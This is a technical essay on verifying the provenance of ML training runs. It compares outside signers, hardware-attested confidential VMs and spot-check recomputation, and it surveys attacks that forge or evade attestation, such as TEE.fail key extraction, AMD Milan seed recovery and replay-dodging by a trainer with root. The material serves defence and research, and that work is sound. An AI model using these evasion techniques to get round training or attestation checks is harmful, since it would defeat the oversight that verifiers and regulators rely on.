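In the cases so far, everything that ran as root was declared code, meaning it came from a repository and container image named in the provenance. A person who logs in to a node and gets a root shell is a different problem, even if the signer is perfectly isolated.

Suppose a run with parameters *P* would have produced weights with hash *X*. Halfway through, an engineer logs in and points the data loader at different files, so the run produces weights with hash *Y*. The signer then accurately copies *P* from its records and signs (*P*, *Y*). The signed provenance is false because it omits the engineer's change, which was also an input to the run, even though nobody stole a key or edited the database. The engineer may not have needed root, since permission to edit one configuration file could have been enough.

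Under SLSA's "Isolated" requirement, the build platform must not open services that allow remote influence on a build unless the provenance records all such interactions as external parameters. On a training cluster, these services include remote login, `kubectl exec` (which runs a command inside an existing container), and notebooks attached to a running job.

Recording every session would satisfy the wording but is hard to do well. The recorder would have to run outside the node, because anyone with root access could switch off one running on it. A verifier would also have little use for the record, because verification compares parameters with expected values, and nobody can say in advance what an engineer should type while repairing a stalled job.

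It is easier to forbid shells on any run that will get Level 3 provenance, and let engineers debug on separate runs that won't. An engineer with a legitimate reason to step in, such as lowering the learning rate when training becomes unstable, can stop the run, change the configuration file, and submit a new run that continues from the last checkpoint. The new provenance records the change and identifies the checkpoint by its digest, and the checkpoint can have provenance of its own. This requires a restart, but it lets outsiders follow what happened.

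Level 3 does not protect against the platform's administrators, who may still be able to log in. In a company that trains on its own cluster, the researchers may also be the administrators, and its provenance then offers little protection against them, wherever the signer is. To claim Level 3 against its own researchers, the company would have to remove their administrative access.

The rule about remote influence covers services that the platform opens, but SLSA permits outside influence that the build itself requests, and it doesn't require the platform to stop a producer from running a risky build. The training code could therefore contain a few lines that connect to an outside server and run whatever commands it sends back. The provenance would name the commit with those lines, so anyone who read the code could see that the build would accept outside commands, but not what those commands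 did. A platform can prevent this by blocking outgoing connections from the nodes, though Level 3 does not require it to.

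## The case for hardware-attested training environments

A signer outside the accelerator nodes protects provenance from the training code, but not from the people who run the cluster. An administrator can edit the job database, and anyone with root on a physical host can normally read or change the memory of every virtual machine on it. A company that rents nodes may not want to trust its cloud provider with that access, and the company's customers may trust neither. If the operator might not be trustworthy, only the hardware can attest to what software ran and hold a key that root on the host can't read.

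Confidential virtual machines are meant to hide their memory from the host and let others check what software they loaded. The processor encrypts the memory and can produce a remote attestation, a hardware-signed report of that software. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

### Binding a key to measured software

Suppose the company trains good/my-model in a confidential virtual machine and wants a signing key that exists only there.

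1. The host loads the machine's first software into memory, and the processor hashes it. If the host changes one byte, this hash (the measurement) changes too. The first software then measures the next piece, such as a disk image, before running it. SLSA's draft Build Environment track relies on the same kind of check.
2. A signing program inside the machine generates a key pair. The private key stays in the encrypted memory.
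3. The program sends a hash of the public key to the security hardware. The hardware puts this hash in a report, together with the measurement and its own firmware version, and signs the report.
4. A verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement and firmware version with the values it expects. It also checks that the hash in the report matches the public key.
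5. If everything matches, a certificate authority issues a certificate for the public key. Alternatively, a key service releases an existing signing key, encrypted so that only this machine can read it.

Users can then check the provenance against the certificate without checking the hardware report. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) suggests this shortcut for signing individual model predictions. In its tests, a hardware report took 23 to 32 milliseconds, while a signature with an already attested key took less than 5. A training run needs so few signatures that either method would be fast enough.

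The verifier also has to know which measurement to expect. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer, lists an open-source tool, sev-snp-measure, that calculates the measurement for AMD machines. Outsiders can calculate it themselves if the company publishes its image. Otherwise, they have to rely on the company or an auditor to tell them what the measurement stands for.

A correct measurement can also be incomplete. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites an attack in which a malicious host got its own code into the kernel of a protected machine through the ACPI tables. The start-up measurement did not cover these tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system.

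### Extending the protection to GPUs

A confidential virtual machine would be of little use for training if its protection didn't cover the GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the GPU starts in a confidential state and encrypts the data it exchanges with the CPU. On a server with several GPUs, the hardware also encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between them.

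The verifier needs two reports, one from the processor about the virtual machine and one from NVIDIA's hardware about the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. The GPU's report covers only the GPU, so the virtual machine's measurement still has to identify the training code.

In this mode, NVIDIA disables detailed profiling and restricts precise timers on the GPU, because both could leak information about the protected work. A team would therefore probably tune its code on unprotected machines first.

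### Root outside the machine and root inside it

Memory encryption isolates a virtual machine from its host, but not the programs inside it from each other. The processor decrypts memory for whatever runs there, so training code with root can read the signing program's key just as it could on an ordinary server. Moving the training and the signer together into a confidential virtual machine therefore doesn't satisfy SLSA Level 3. It may make things worse for users, because a stolen key would come with a hardware-backed certificate.

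Something else has to separate the signer from the training code. One option is a locked image, a read-only disk image that the verifier can identify by its hash. ExclaveFL, a research system by Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026), uses a Linux feature called dm-verity for this. As the machine reads each disk block, dm-verity checks it against a tree of hashes, and the hash at the top of the tree becomes part of the attestation. Swapping a file on the disk therefore either causes an error or changes the top hash.

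A company can keep engineers from logging in during a run by leaving every login service out of the locked image, and outsiders can use the measurement to confirm that it did so. But the lock only controls which software the machine loads. If the approved image includes a malicious library that runs as root, the library can still take the key from memory. The image must therefore run the training code without root, or the verifier must trust every library in it.

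If the training code needs root, the signer can run in a more privileged layer of the same virtual machine. SEV-SNP divides a virtual machine into privilege levels, and the processor stops code at a lower level from accessing the memory of a higher one, even if that code has root in the guest operating system. Guo and colleagues run the training at a lower level and put a virtual TPM at the highest. A TPM is a security chip that stores measurements and signs them, and a virtual TPM does the same in software. AMD's security processor certifies the virtual TPM's key when the machine starts.

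This barrier is weaker than separate hardware because the virtual TPM runs on the main processor and shares caches with code that an attacker may control. The attacker might be able to work out the key from cache timing. Guo and colleagues would prefer AMD's security processor to do the signing, without relying on any secret in the guest, but only AMD can make the necessary firmware changes.

A company could also put its provenance signer in an enclave, a protected region of memory that belongs to one program. Intel uses this design for its own attestation keys. A program called the quoting enclave signs reports for TDX virtual machines, and by design neither root in the virtual machine nor root on the host can read its memory.

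| Where the signing key is | Can root on the host read it? | Can training code read it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the guest, where the training code has root | No | Yes |
| In a locked image, where the training code lacks root | No | Only through a flaw in the guest's software |
| In a more privileged layer of the guest | No | Only through a flaw in that layer or a side channel |
| In a separate enclave | No | Only through a flaw in the enclave or a side channel |

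The answers in the middle column assume that the hardware works as designed and nobody attacks it physically.

Code that can't read a signing key may still be able to use it. In ExclaveFL, the program that prepares each record runs at the same level as the training, and the virtual TPM signs whatever hash it receives. Training code with root could therefore send it the hash of a false record, much as the attackers at Adobe got malicious programs signed with a well-guarded key. The virtual TPM would add the machine's code measurement to the signature, though, and the training code can't choose that measurement. A TPM can update the register that holds it only by combining the old value with a new measurement, as new = *H*(old ∥ *x*), where *H* is a hash function and *x* is the new measurement. Root can therefore change the register but can't set it to the value for a different image.

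As with "Level 2+", a thief could write any provenance body but not the certificate. For Level 3, the repository, commit, configuration and choice of data must come from the measured image or from records kept by the privileged layer. The training code should supply only the digest of the weights.

### Three systems that attest training

Laminator runs the entire training program inside an Intel enclave. The enclave's measurement covers the Python code and the libraries it loads. The program hashes the training data and settings as it reads them, trains the model, and writes a short document listing the hashes of the data, the settings and the finished model. It then places a hash of this document in a hardware report. Hashing and attestation added at most 0.32% to the running time. For the slowest model, which trained for about 59 hours, they took 0.12 seconds. These figures don't include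 the slowdown from running in an enclave, and the experiments used only ordinary processors and models of up to 14.7 million parameters.

In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) extend the idea to a model's whole history, from data preparation to deployment. They assume that the company operating the training machines, the site distributing the model, and even the model's producer may be malicious. They trust the verifiers and the service that keeps the records, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels.

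In Atlas, each stage runs in a protected machine, and a client program hashes the stage's inputs and outputs. When the stage ends, the client signs a record with a key generated in the protected environment. The record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its datasets. An extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, stores the records.

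The prototype uses Intel TDX and Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs. In preliminary tests, mainly of fine-tuning the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results, training slowed by less than 8%. Spoczynski and colleagues say attesting GPUs is still difficult and leave training across several nodes to future work.

The *Atlas* client is a sidecar, a container that runs beside the training job and monitors it. *Atlas* does not describe a barrier that would stop training code with root in the same virtual machine from reading the sidecar's key or changing what it records. The design therefore gives more assurance about the operator than about the training code. An operator could add such a barrier by moving the signing key to a more privileged layer and having that layer record the inputs.

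ExclaveFL appeared as a preprint in 2024 and as a conference paper in November 2026. It is designed for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model on their own private data and send updates to a central server. Guo and colleagues make two criticisms of earlier systems. The first is that a report made at start-up does not show which data the machine later used. The second is that many systems attest a key and then keep it in the guest's memory, where a side channel could expose it. Anyone who extracted the key could send false updates from an unprotected machine and still appear to be attested.

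ExclaveFL therefore attests every step as it happens. Each record contains the hashes of a step's code, inputs and outputs. An auditor links two records if an output of one is an input of the other:

(*v*, *u*) is a link if in(*v*) ∩ out(*u*) ≠ ∅.

If someone changes a model update between two steps, the hashes no longer match and the graph is missing a link. If a participant skips the step that removes personal data, the graph has the wrong shape. With 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, the auditor took 19 seconds to check all the signatures and build the graph.

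### The cost of protecting many nodes

On a single server with eight B200 GPUs, protection slows training moderately. Asad and Grunseid trained a dense 41-billion-parameter model with and without protection, and each step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. A mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters, which uses only part of its network for each input, took 11% longer. With FP8, an 8-bit number format, the dense model took 24% longer. The slowdown came entirely from encrypting traffic between GPUs, while the calculations ran at full speed.

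Earlier results were much worse. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that protecting four GPUs made each training step take about eight times as long on average, and up to 41.6 times as long for the worst-affected model. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but encrypted communication between GPUs is again the main concern.

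The problem is harder between servers. Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks it. The data has to pass through both servers' processors to get from one GPU to the other. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training over this route, but they found that the encrypted connection between a processor and one GPU carries about 10 GB per second.

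By a rough calculation, this could slow the 64-node run of good/my-model. At the same precision as the weights, the gradients (the corrections that the nodes average after each step) also take up 140 GB, or 17.5 GB for each of the eight GPUs in a node. To average them in the usual way, each GPU sends 2 × 63/64 times its share, or about 34 GB. This takes at least 3.4 seconds per step at 10 GB per second, compared with 0.7 seconds over a 400-gigabit network card. Some of the transfer can overlap with computation, so training might not slow down by the full difference.

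ExclaveFL ran across several machines, with one H100 GPU in each of four confidential virtual machines. Training GPT-2 took 11,897 seconds instead of 10,721, about 11% longer. The training itself slowed by only 3%, and more than half of the extra time went on coordination and communication. But the machines exchanged updates in only ten rounds over more than three hours. An ordinary run on 64 nodes exchanges gradients at every step, so its slowdown could be much larger.

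A newer standard, TDISP, lets a virtual machine bring devices such as network cards inside its protection. This would restore the direct route between GPUs and the network, but the hardware and drivers for it were not yet available on the system Asad and Grunseid tested.

The 64 machines also have to check one another's reports, directly or through a coordinator. A single unprotected node could send altered gradients to the rest, and a signer that had checked only its own node would not detect this.

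### Physical attacks on attestation keys

Everything so far depends on the chip's attestation key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys from current Intel servers. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises how it works.

These servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers put an interposer, a small circuit that records traffic, between the processor and a memory module. To make a signature, the processor picks a secret number *k* and works through it a few bits at a time, fetching a precomputed value from a table for each group of bits. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every table entry, watched which ones the processor fetched, and from that reconstructed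 *k* without decrypting the traffic.

For the kind of signature Intel uses, knowing *k* is enough to get the private key. A signature (*r*, *s*) on a message with hash *h* satisfies

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*,

where *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who knows *k* can solve this for *d* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹ mod *n*. The researchers needed only one signature.

The equipment, mostly secondhand, cost less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker also needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, because the target data has to pass through the memory module that the interposer monitors. The server's operator or a technician with administrative access can therefore carry out the attack, but training code with root in a virtual machine or a remote hacker with root on the host can't.

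With Intel's key, the attacker can sign any report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says that the researchers' forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. Chuang and colleagues also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and ran unprotected GPU work while passing NVIDIA's attestation. An attacker could do the same with a training run and bind their own signing key to a report that names the approved image for good/my-model.

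On AMD's newest servers, the researchers extracted an application's signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the chip's own attestation key, so they can't forge hardware reports. However, a provenance signer running in such a virtual machine would use the same kind of application key. An operator could steal that key and sign false provenance while leaving the genuine report and certificate in place.

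TEE.fail followed two attacks on older DDR4 memory, WireTap and Battering RAM. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM used a cheap interposer that behaved normally until the attackers flipped a switch, then redirected the processor to memory they controlled. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that each Intel processor has its own key, but a verifier can't determine whether a report came from that processor or from someone who copied its key. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel processor will therefore accept forgeries made anywhere with one stolen key.

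Neither chip maker plans to fix this on existing processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, confirms that the attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel has told the researchers that a microcode update can't change how memory encryption works. AMD also considers the attack out of scope and plans no firmware update, according to the forum post.

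### A software attack on older AMD chips

In 2026, Shen and Qin showed that an operator can extract the root secret from AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, known as Milan, without touching the hardware. The attacker needs root access to the host and the ability to rewrite the motherboard's firmware, which an operator can often do remotely.

AMD designed these chips so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. Each chip has a secret seed, which it hashes repeatedly to produce a separate signing key for each firmware version. Newer versions use fewer hashes, and hashes can't be reversed, so an attacker who breaks old firmware can't calculate a newer key. But anyone with the original seed can calculate every version's key.

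Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. This code couldn't read the seed, which the chip stores in fuses, but it could write to the fuses. Writing a 1 to a bit changes the resulting key only if the bit was 0. They could therefore recover all 256 bits by writing to one at a time, restarting the server after each write and checking whether the key had changed. The process overwrites the chip's seed, but the attacker keeps a copy of the original and can use it to forge reports for any firmware version.

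AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This is a weak answer for verifiers, because separate keys were meant to stop old flaws from mattering once a server runs new firmware, and an attacker with the seed can claim to run whichever version the verifier demands. A cautious verifier should reject all Milan processors. Guo and colleagues ran ExclaveFL's non-GPU tests on processors of this generation and its GPU tests on a newer one.

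### Whom the hardware still keeps out

These attacks help some adversaries much more than others. An attacker who breaks out of a GPU container and gets root on the host still can't read a confidential virtual machine's memory, unless they also find a flaw in the protection. The same goes for a cloud employee with remote access but no way into the data centre, if the processors are newer than Milan. Hardware attestation gives protection in both cases, while a signer on an ordinary server would not protect a run from the cloud employee.

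Hardware attestation gives much less protection against a company that trains in its own building and wants to convince outsiders. The company has physical access to the machines and controls the host's operating system, so it can carry out the TEE.fail attack on them. A regulator who receives an attested statement about the training of good/my-model would have to trust that the company had not done this.

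Chuang and colleagues suggest that verifiers accept only processors known to be in physically secure places. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) calls a similar approach "data center execution assurance". Verifiers would keep a list of approved processors, such as those in a large cloud provider's data centre, and reject reports from any others. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would no longer work, but users would again depend on the provider's guards and technicians. This may be a reasonable trade-off for a company that rents its nodes, because a rogue administrator would need physical access as well as control of the host. A company that owns its nodes would need an independent party to control access to them.

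## The case for checking the computation as well as guarding the key

Placing the signer outside the nodes or keeping the key in attested hardware protects the signature and the facts that the platform records. The signature then shows who made the statement about training, but neither measure checks whether the finished weights came from the recorded training. If the nodes training good/my-model uploaded a different model, the signed statement would still name good/my-model's commit and settings.

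Users of a compiled program can sometimes rebuild it and compare the result, but repeating a training run of several weeks on 512 GPUs would cost far too much. It is cheaper to repeat a small random share of the training steps and sign only if the results match.

### An enclave that rechecks the GPU

In *GOAT*, Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020) apply this idea to training on rented GPUs. They assume an attacker controls the GPU and all the software on the host. They trust only an Intel enclave on the server's main processor, and they keep the model's weights and the signing key inside that enclave.

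At each step, the enclave chooses the training examples and the GPU computes the gradients. The enclave clips the gradients to a narrow range and updates the weights itself. It also picks some steps at random and recomputes them later, while the GPU carries on. If every recomputed step matches, the enclave signs a hash that covers the weights, the training data, a version number and the customer's public key. (To serve as SLSA provenance, the message would also need the code's commit and the settings.)

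Without clipping, one false gradient could change the model completely, and a random check would probably miss it. Clipping forces an attacker to keep cheating for many steps to plant a backdoor. In experiments on small image models, attacks at randomly chosen steps failed altogether.

If the attacker corrupts each step with probability *c*, the chance that *n* rechecks all miss the corruption is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. For a 99.99% chance of catching an attacker who corrupts 0.5% of steps, the enclave needs about 1,840 rechecks, however long the run is. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues calculate that this is less than 1% of the steps in a training run on ImageNet, a large image collection.

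The GOAT paper reports that its method trains 2 to 20 times faster than an enclave working alone. Some of the gain comes from a shortcut for checking matrix multiplication. To test whether *AB* = *C*, the enclave picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For *N* × *N* matrices, this takes on the order of *N*² operations instead of *N*³.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division of work for differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. The trainer clips each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. Noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim it was added.

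In this system, a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors keeps the weights and generates the noise, while an ordinary GPU computes and clips the gradients. The GPU must submit its result before the virtual machine secretly decides whether to recheck that step, so the trainer can't choose to cheat only on unchecked steps. The virtual machine also withholds the step's noise until the GPU has submitted its result, so the trainer can't choose a gradient that cancels the noise.

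If each step has a 10% chance of being rechecked, the system has a 99.5% chance of catching a trainer who fakes 50 steps. On language tasks, rechecking at this rate made private training 4.4% to 14.9% slower than on an unchecked GPU. Training entirely on the protected processors took 8 to 9.2 times as long. Checking slowed training more for an image model, where rechecking 5% of steps added 30.6% to the training time. All these tests used a single GPU and models with at most a few hundred million parameters.

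A GPU and a processor round numbers differently, so their results differ slightly even when nobody cheats. The checker has to tolerate these differences, which lets a cheater hide small changes among them. Ge and colleagues therefore add up the differences found in checked steps and stop the run if the total exceeds a budget. For GPT-2, this limits the hidden changes over a whole run to about 9.5 times the largest gradient that clipping allows, with at most a 5% chance that a run exceeds the limit and still passes.

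Both systems are designed to work even if the attacker has root, although an operator who can extract keys from the processor, as in TEE.fail, could still forge the signature. The protected side has to run the model's computation to recheck it, but the project's own code must not run there beside the signing key. GOAT's enclave runs its own modified version of DarkNet, a neural-network library, instead of the project's code. A system that has to run the project's code should recheck the computation in one protected environment and sign in another.

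### How many false steps get through

Suppose a checker selects each step independently with probability *q*, and *k* steps are false. If a check always exposes a false step, the chance that all *k* go undetected is (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

Now suppose the good/my-model run has 100,000 steps, and someone trains on undeclared data during some of them.

| False steps | Chance of escaping if the checker selects 1% | Chance of escaping if the checker selects 10% |
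|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Practically none |

A checker that selects 1% of steps has a 99% chance of catching the cheater if at least 459 steps are false, which is less than half a percent of this run. If the checker selects 10% of steps, 44 false steps are enough.

Spot checks therefore work well against sustained cheating but poorly against a few harmful steps. Ge and colleagues found that 50 false steps improved accuracy by less than one percentage point on most tasks, and by no more than 2.3 points on any task. But those attacks aimed to improve overall accuracy. In the worst case, where every false step targets the same person's record, they calculate that the privacy guarantee could become hundreds of times weaker.

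The formula also assumes that the cheater gets only one try. With 100 false steps and 1% of steps checked, a trainer who could quietly abandon failed runs would need fewer than three attempts on average to pass. The verifier must therefore register each run at the start and count an abandoned run as a failure.

### A signed record of every update

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) put the checker on the trainer's own machine and don't require special hardware. They want to let researchers prove which data a model was trained on without handing over the whole run. A program that runs beside the training code produces a chain of signed records.

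1. At the start, the program records a single-use number, which the verifier registers, along with hashes of the initial weights and of the compiled training step.
2. For each update, it records a hash of the data, and fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state before and after. (The optimizer is the part of the training code that turns gradients into changes to the weights.)
3. It derives a random number from these records and a secret. In the tests, this number triggered a replay for 1% of updates. The program then restores the earlier state, runs the compiled step again and compares the results.
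4. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one. It then derives a new signing key from the old one with a one-way hash, so each key signs only one record.

To fingerprint the weights quickly, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix *Q* and hashes the result. A change *δ* to one row of weights goes undetected only if *δQ* = 0. Because *Q* is random, such a change must affect at least *l* + 1 weights in the row, where *l* is the number of columns in *Q*. A verifier can later fingerprint the finished model and look for its fingerprint in the chain. The verifier can also use the data hashes to test whether a particular passage was in the training data.

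Liu and Sharma tested models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% replay, the program almost always detected when data had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found necessary to poison a model. For a 2.02-billion-parameter model split across two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

Their worst-case proof gives a weaker guarantee than (1 − *q*)ᵏ. A replay compares the fingerprint, the optimizer's state and one randomly chosen weight. If a false update changed 22 of the 2.02 billion weights, escaped the fingerprint and left the optimizer's state correct, a replay would have about a 1 in 92 million chance of detecting it. Such a small change may not matter much. When Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model's behaviour while keeping its fingerprint, the fingerprint still exposed every altered model they reported.

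A more serious gap is that the protocol doesn't limit how far one update can move the weights. A trainer could replace the model in a single false update, and if only 1% of updates are replayed, this would go undetected 99% of the time. Ge and colleagues check the size of every gradient, whether or not they recompute it. A similar limit on every update would close most of this gap.

### A key hidden in obfuscated code

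Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer has full user-level control of the training scripts, memory and storage, and that no boundary separates the trainer from the signing program. SLSA Level 3 forbids this arrangement.

The practical version relies on white-box cryptography, which is meant to hide a key inside a program from someone who can read and run that program. The keys come from an obfuscated virtual machine, a small software interpreter for disguised instructions. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate this code, modify it undetected, or extract it and run it elsewhere.

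Hiding the key isn't enough. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) distinguishes security against key extraction from security against code lifting, and warns that a scheme that prevents only key extraction might offer no security at all. A trainer who lifted the obfuscated code could feed it invented fingerprints and get valid signatures without extracting the key.

White-box signing has a poor record so far. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* describes a 2021 contest to hide the key of a common signature scheme from attackers with full control of the machine. Attackers broke all 97 entries, each within 35 hours. Liu and Sharma's design may be stronger, but they tested it only lightly. They gave the packaged software to an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid but false record, which it had not managed after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a professional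 security audit.

A trainer with root access has more power than Liu and Sharma's threat model allows. Parts of the checker share a Python interpreter with the training code. The checker looks for altered functions and rejects risky operations, a defence Liu and Sharma call best-effort. A trainer with root can pause the process and change its memory between those checks.

A trainer with root access could also defeat the random replay without finding the key. The trainer saves a copy of the machine's memory, makes a false update and waits for the random number. If the number triggers a replay, the trainer restores the saved copy and tries a slightly different false update. With a 1% chance of replay, the second attempt will almost certainly pass. Restoring the copy also restores the old signing key, so the verifier sees one unbroken chain and no sign of the abandoned run.

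An operator could prevent this by moving the signer to another machine and having it draw the random number only after it receives the fingerprints. The training code could still send false fingerprints, but it couldn't change them after the signer had chosen which steps to check.

Liu and Sharma also name a slower alternative, a zero-knowledge virtual machine. It runs a program and produces a mathematical proof that the program ran correctly, and others can check the proof without seeing the program's private inputs. Their formal security argument assumes a link of this kind between the signing program and its host, but the running times they report are for the obfuscated version. The proof would remain sound even if the trainer had root access. However, it hides the inputs only from the verifier. They would all be visible on the trainer's machine, so the random numbers would still have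 to come from outside.

Current proofs of training are very slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to a fixed model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, so proving even 1% of the steps would take about ten times as long as the training.

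### Who could replay a closed model's steps

To replay a training step, a checker needs the weights and optimizer state from just before it, the same data, and a way to handle rounding differences. GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, so two correct runs of the same step can give slightly different results.

One solution is to force every operation to give identical results. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) puts the overhead at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The overhead rises sharply if a run splits individual matrix operations across GPUs, as many large runs do. Existing settings that make communication between those GPUs repeatable reduce its bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

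The other solution is to accept small differences. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much gradients differ between honest runs on different GPUs, then rejects anything outside that range. The system is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company commits to saved states of the run, and a committee replays randomly chosen intervals. This added 14.3% to the computation. The system caught every attack in the tests, including some that got past three earlier methods.

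The committee needs the starting model, the training data and the saved states. Su and colleagues say their system doesn't keep data private during disputes, and they assume that most of the committee is honest. The system could work for a model with public data, but a company with a closed model would probably refuse to share its model and data.

Such a company could have its own platform team replay steps on machines the researchers can't access. Replaying 1% of the good/my-model run would take about two-thirds of the computing done by one of its 64 nodes. If an engineer logged in to a node and switched the training data for a few thousand steps, the replay would very probably reveal the switch, but an outside signer wouldn't detect it. The replay machines also must not hold the signing key, because they run the project's code.

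Replay can miss a malicious library in the declared code, though. The library will run again on the replay machine, and if it poisons the model the same way each time, the results will match. Replay can catch a library that downloads replacement weights from the attacker's server, as long as the replay machine has no network access. Outsiders would also have to trust the platform team.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way for outsiders to check a training run without seeing the data or the model's design. During training, the company publishes hashes of intermediate results. When an auditor challenges a step, the company reruns it and gives a zero-knowledge proof that a random sample of the step's operations is correct. The auditor also installs devices that record traffic between the nodes, since otherwise the company could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never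 happened.

They estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs. They think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, and they list 13 open problems. Their design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both common in current frontier models.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that relies less on new mathematics. It also records network traffic, but it would rerun randomly chosen parts of the work in air-gapped facilities, which have no connection to outside networks. Small trusted components would compare the results and control what information leaves these facilities. The company would have to let its weights and data into the facilities and trust those components to keep them there. The system would use zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they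 mature.

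## Where the positions part, tested on one forged training claim

Suppose the team behind good/my-model wants provenance indicating that its weights, *W*, came from reviewed training code, *C*, and a dataset, *D*. The team also trained on a second dataset, *D′*, and wants to hide this, perhaps because *D′* contains customers' private messages.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define the verifier's task formally. A developer who reports the true dataset should pass the verifier's tests with probability at least 1 − *δ*₁. One who reports a different dataset should fail with probability at least 1 − *δ*₂, whatever feasible trick they try. Both values of *δ* should be far below one half.

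*D′* can get into the model in several ways. A library in the container image can download it, or an engineer can add it to a data directory during the run. The team can also train on *D′* first and start the declared run from the resulting model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, gives this as its example of how a developer might cheat. The team can also train *W* elsewhere and have the declared run copy it to the output.

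### The same false claim under three signers

| False part of the claim | Signer outside the nodes | Attested environment | Signer that rechecks steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nodes ran other code than *C* | Stops it, if nobody can log in to the nodes | Stops it, if the measurement covers *C* and its libraries | Catches it, if enough steps give different results |
| The nodes received other data in place of *D* | Stops it, if the platform fetches *D* by its digest | Stops it, if a protected layer hashes the data | Catches it, given enough false steps |
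| The code also fetched *D′* | Lets it through | Lets it through, unless every input passes through the protected layer | Catches it, given enough false steps and a replay machine that can't reach *D′* |
| The starting weights had already learned from *D′* | Lets it through, if the code downloads them itself | Lets it through, unless the starting weights need a record of their own | Lets it through, unless the signer also checks the starting weights |
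| The run copied *W* from elsewhere | Lets it through | Lets it through, unless the measured code can't load outside files | Catches it, if the signer limits how far one update can move the weights |
| Whom the verifier must trust | The administrators who control the job records and the signer | The chip maker, anyone with physical access to the machines, and the reviewers of the image | Whoever chooses and replays the steps, and whoever guards the signing key |

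The case in the row on starting weights defeats all three designs unless they take extra precautions. The attested system that Spoczynski and colleagues propose links each run's record to the records of its inputs. A verifier who requires such a record for the starting weights would either find *D′* in it or find the record missing.

A signer that rechecks training steps needs a different precaution. The simplest way to fake a training history is to claim that the finished weights were the random starting point. A verifier can test whether the starting weights look random, but according to Choi and colleagues, such tests are loose enough to let an attacker choose a convenient starting point. An attacker can also construct training examples that push the weights towards a model they already have. Choi and colleagues therefore have the developer commit in advance to a random seed that fixes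 both the starting weights and the order of the data.

Without such a commitment, two different histories could lead to the same *W* and both pass a replay. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes the resulting contradiction, in which a developer appears both to have trained and not to have trained the model on certain examples.

### What the statement claims about the weights

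*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes two kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest, while a provenance claim adds that someone made the model by a stated process from stated inputs. A provenance claim could mean either that the process received those inputs or that it received only those inputs. The team's statement is true in the first sense and false in the second.

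SLSA Level 3 supports only the first sense. Under SLSA's argument about forged digests, a build may copy a file straight from its input to its output, and SLSA explicitly allows a build process to be a "no-op", which does nothing. The list of dependencies may also be incomplete. Level 3 provenance for a model therefore shows that a run with the declared parameters output *W*, but not that training produced *W* or that *D* had any effect on it.

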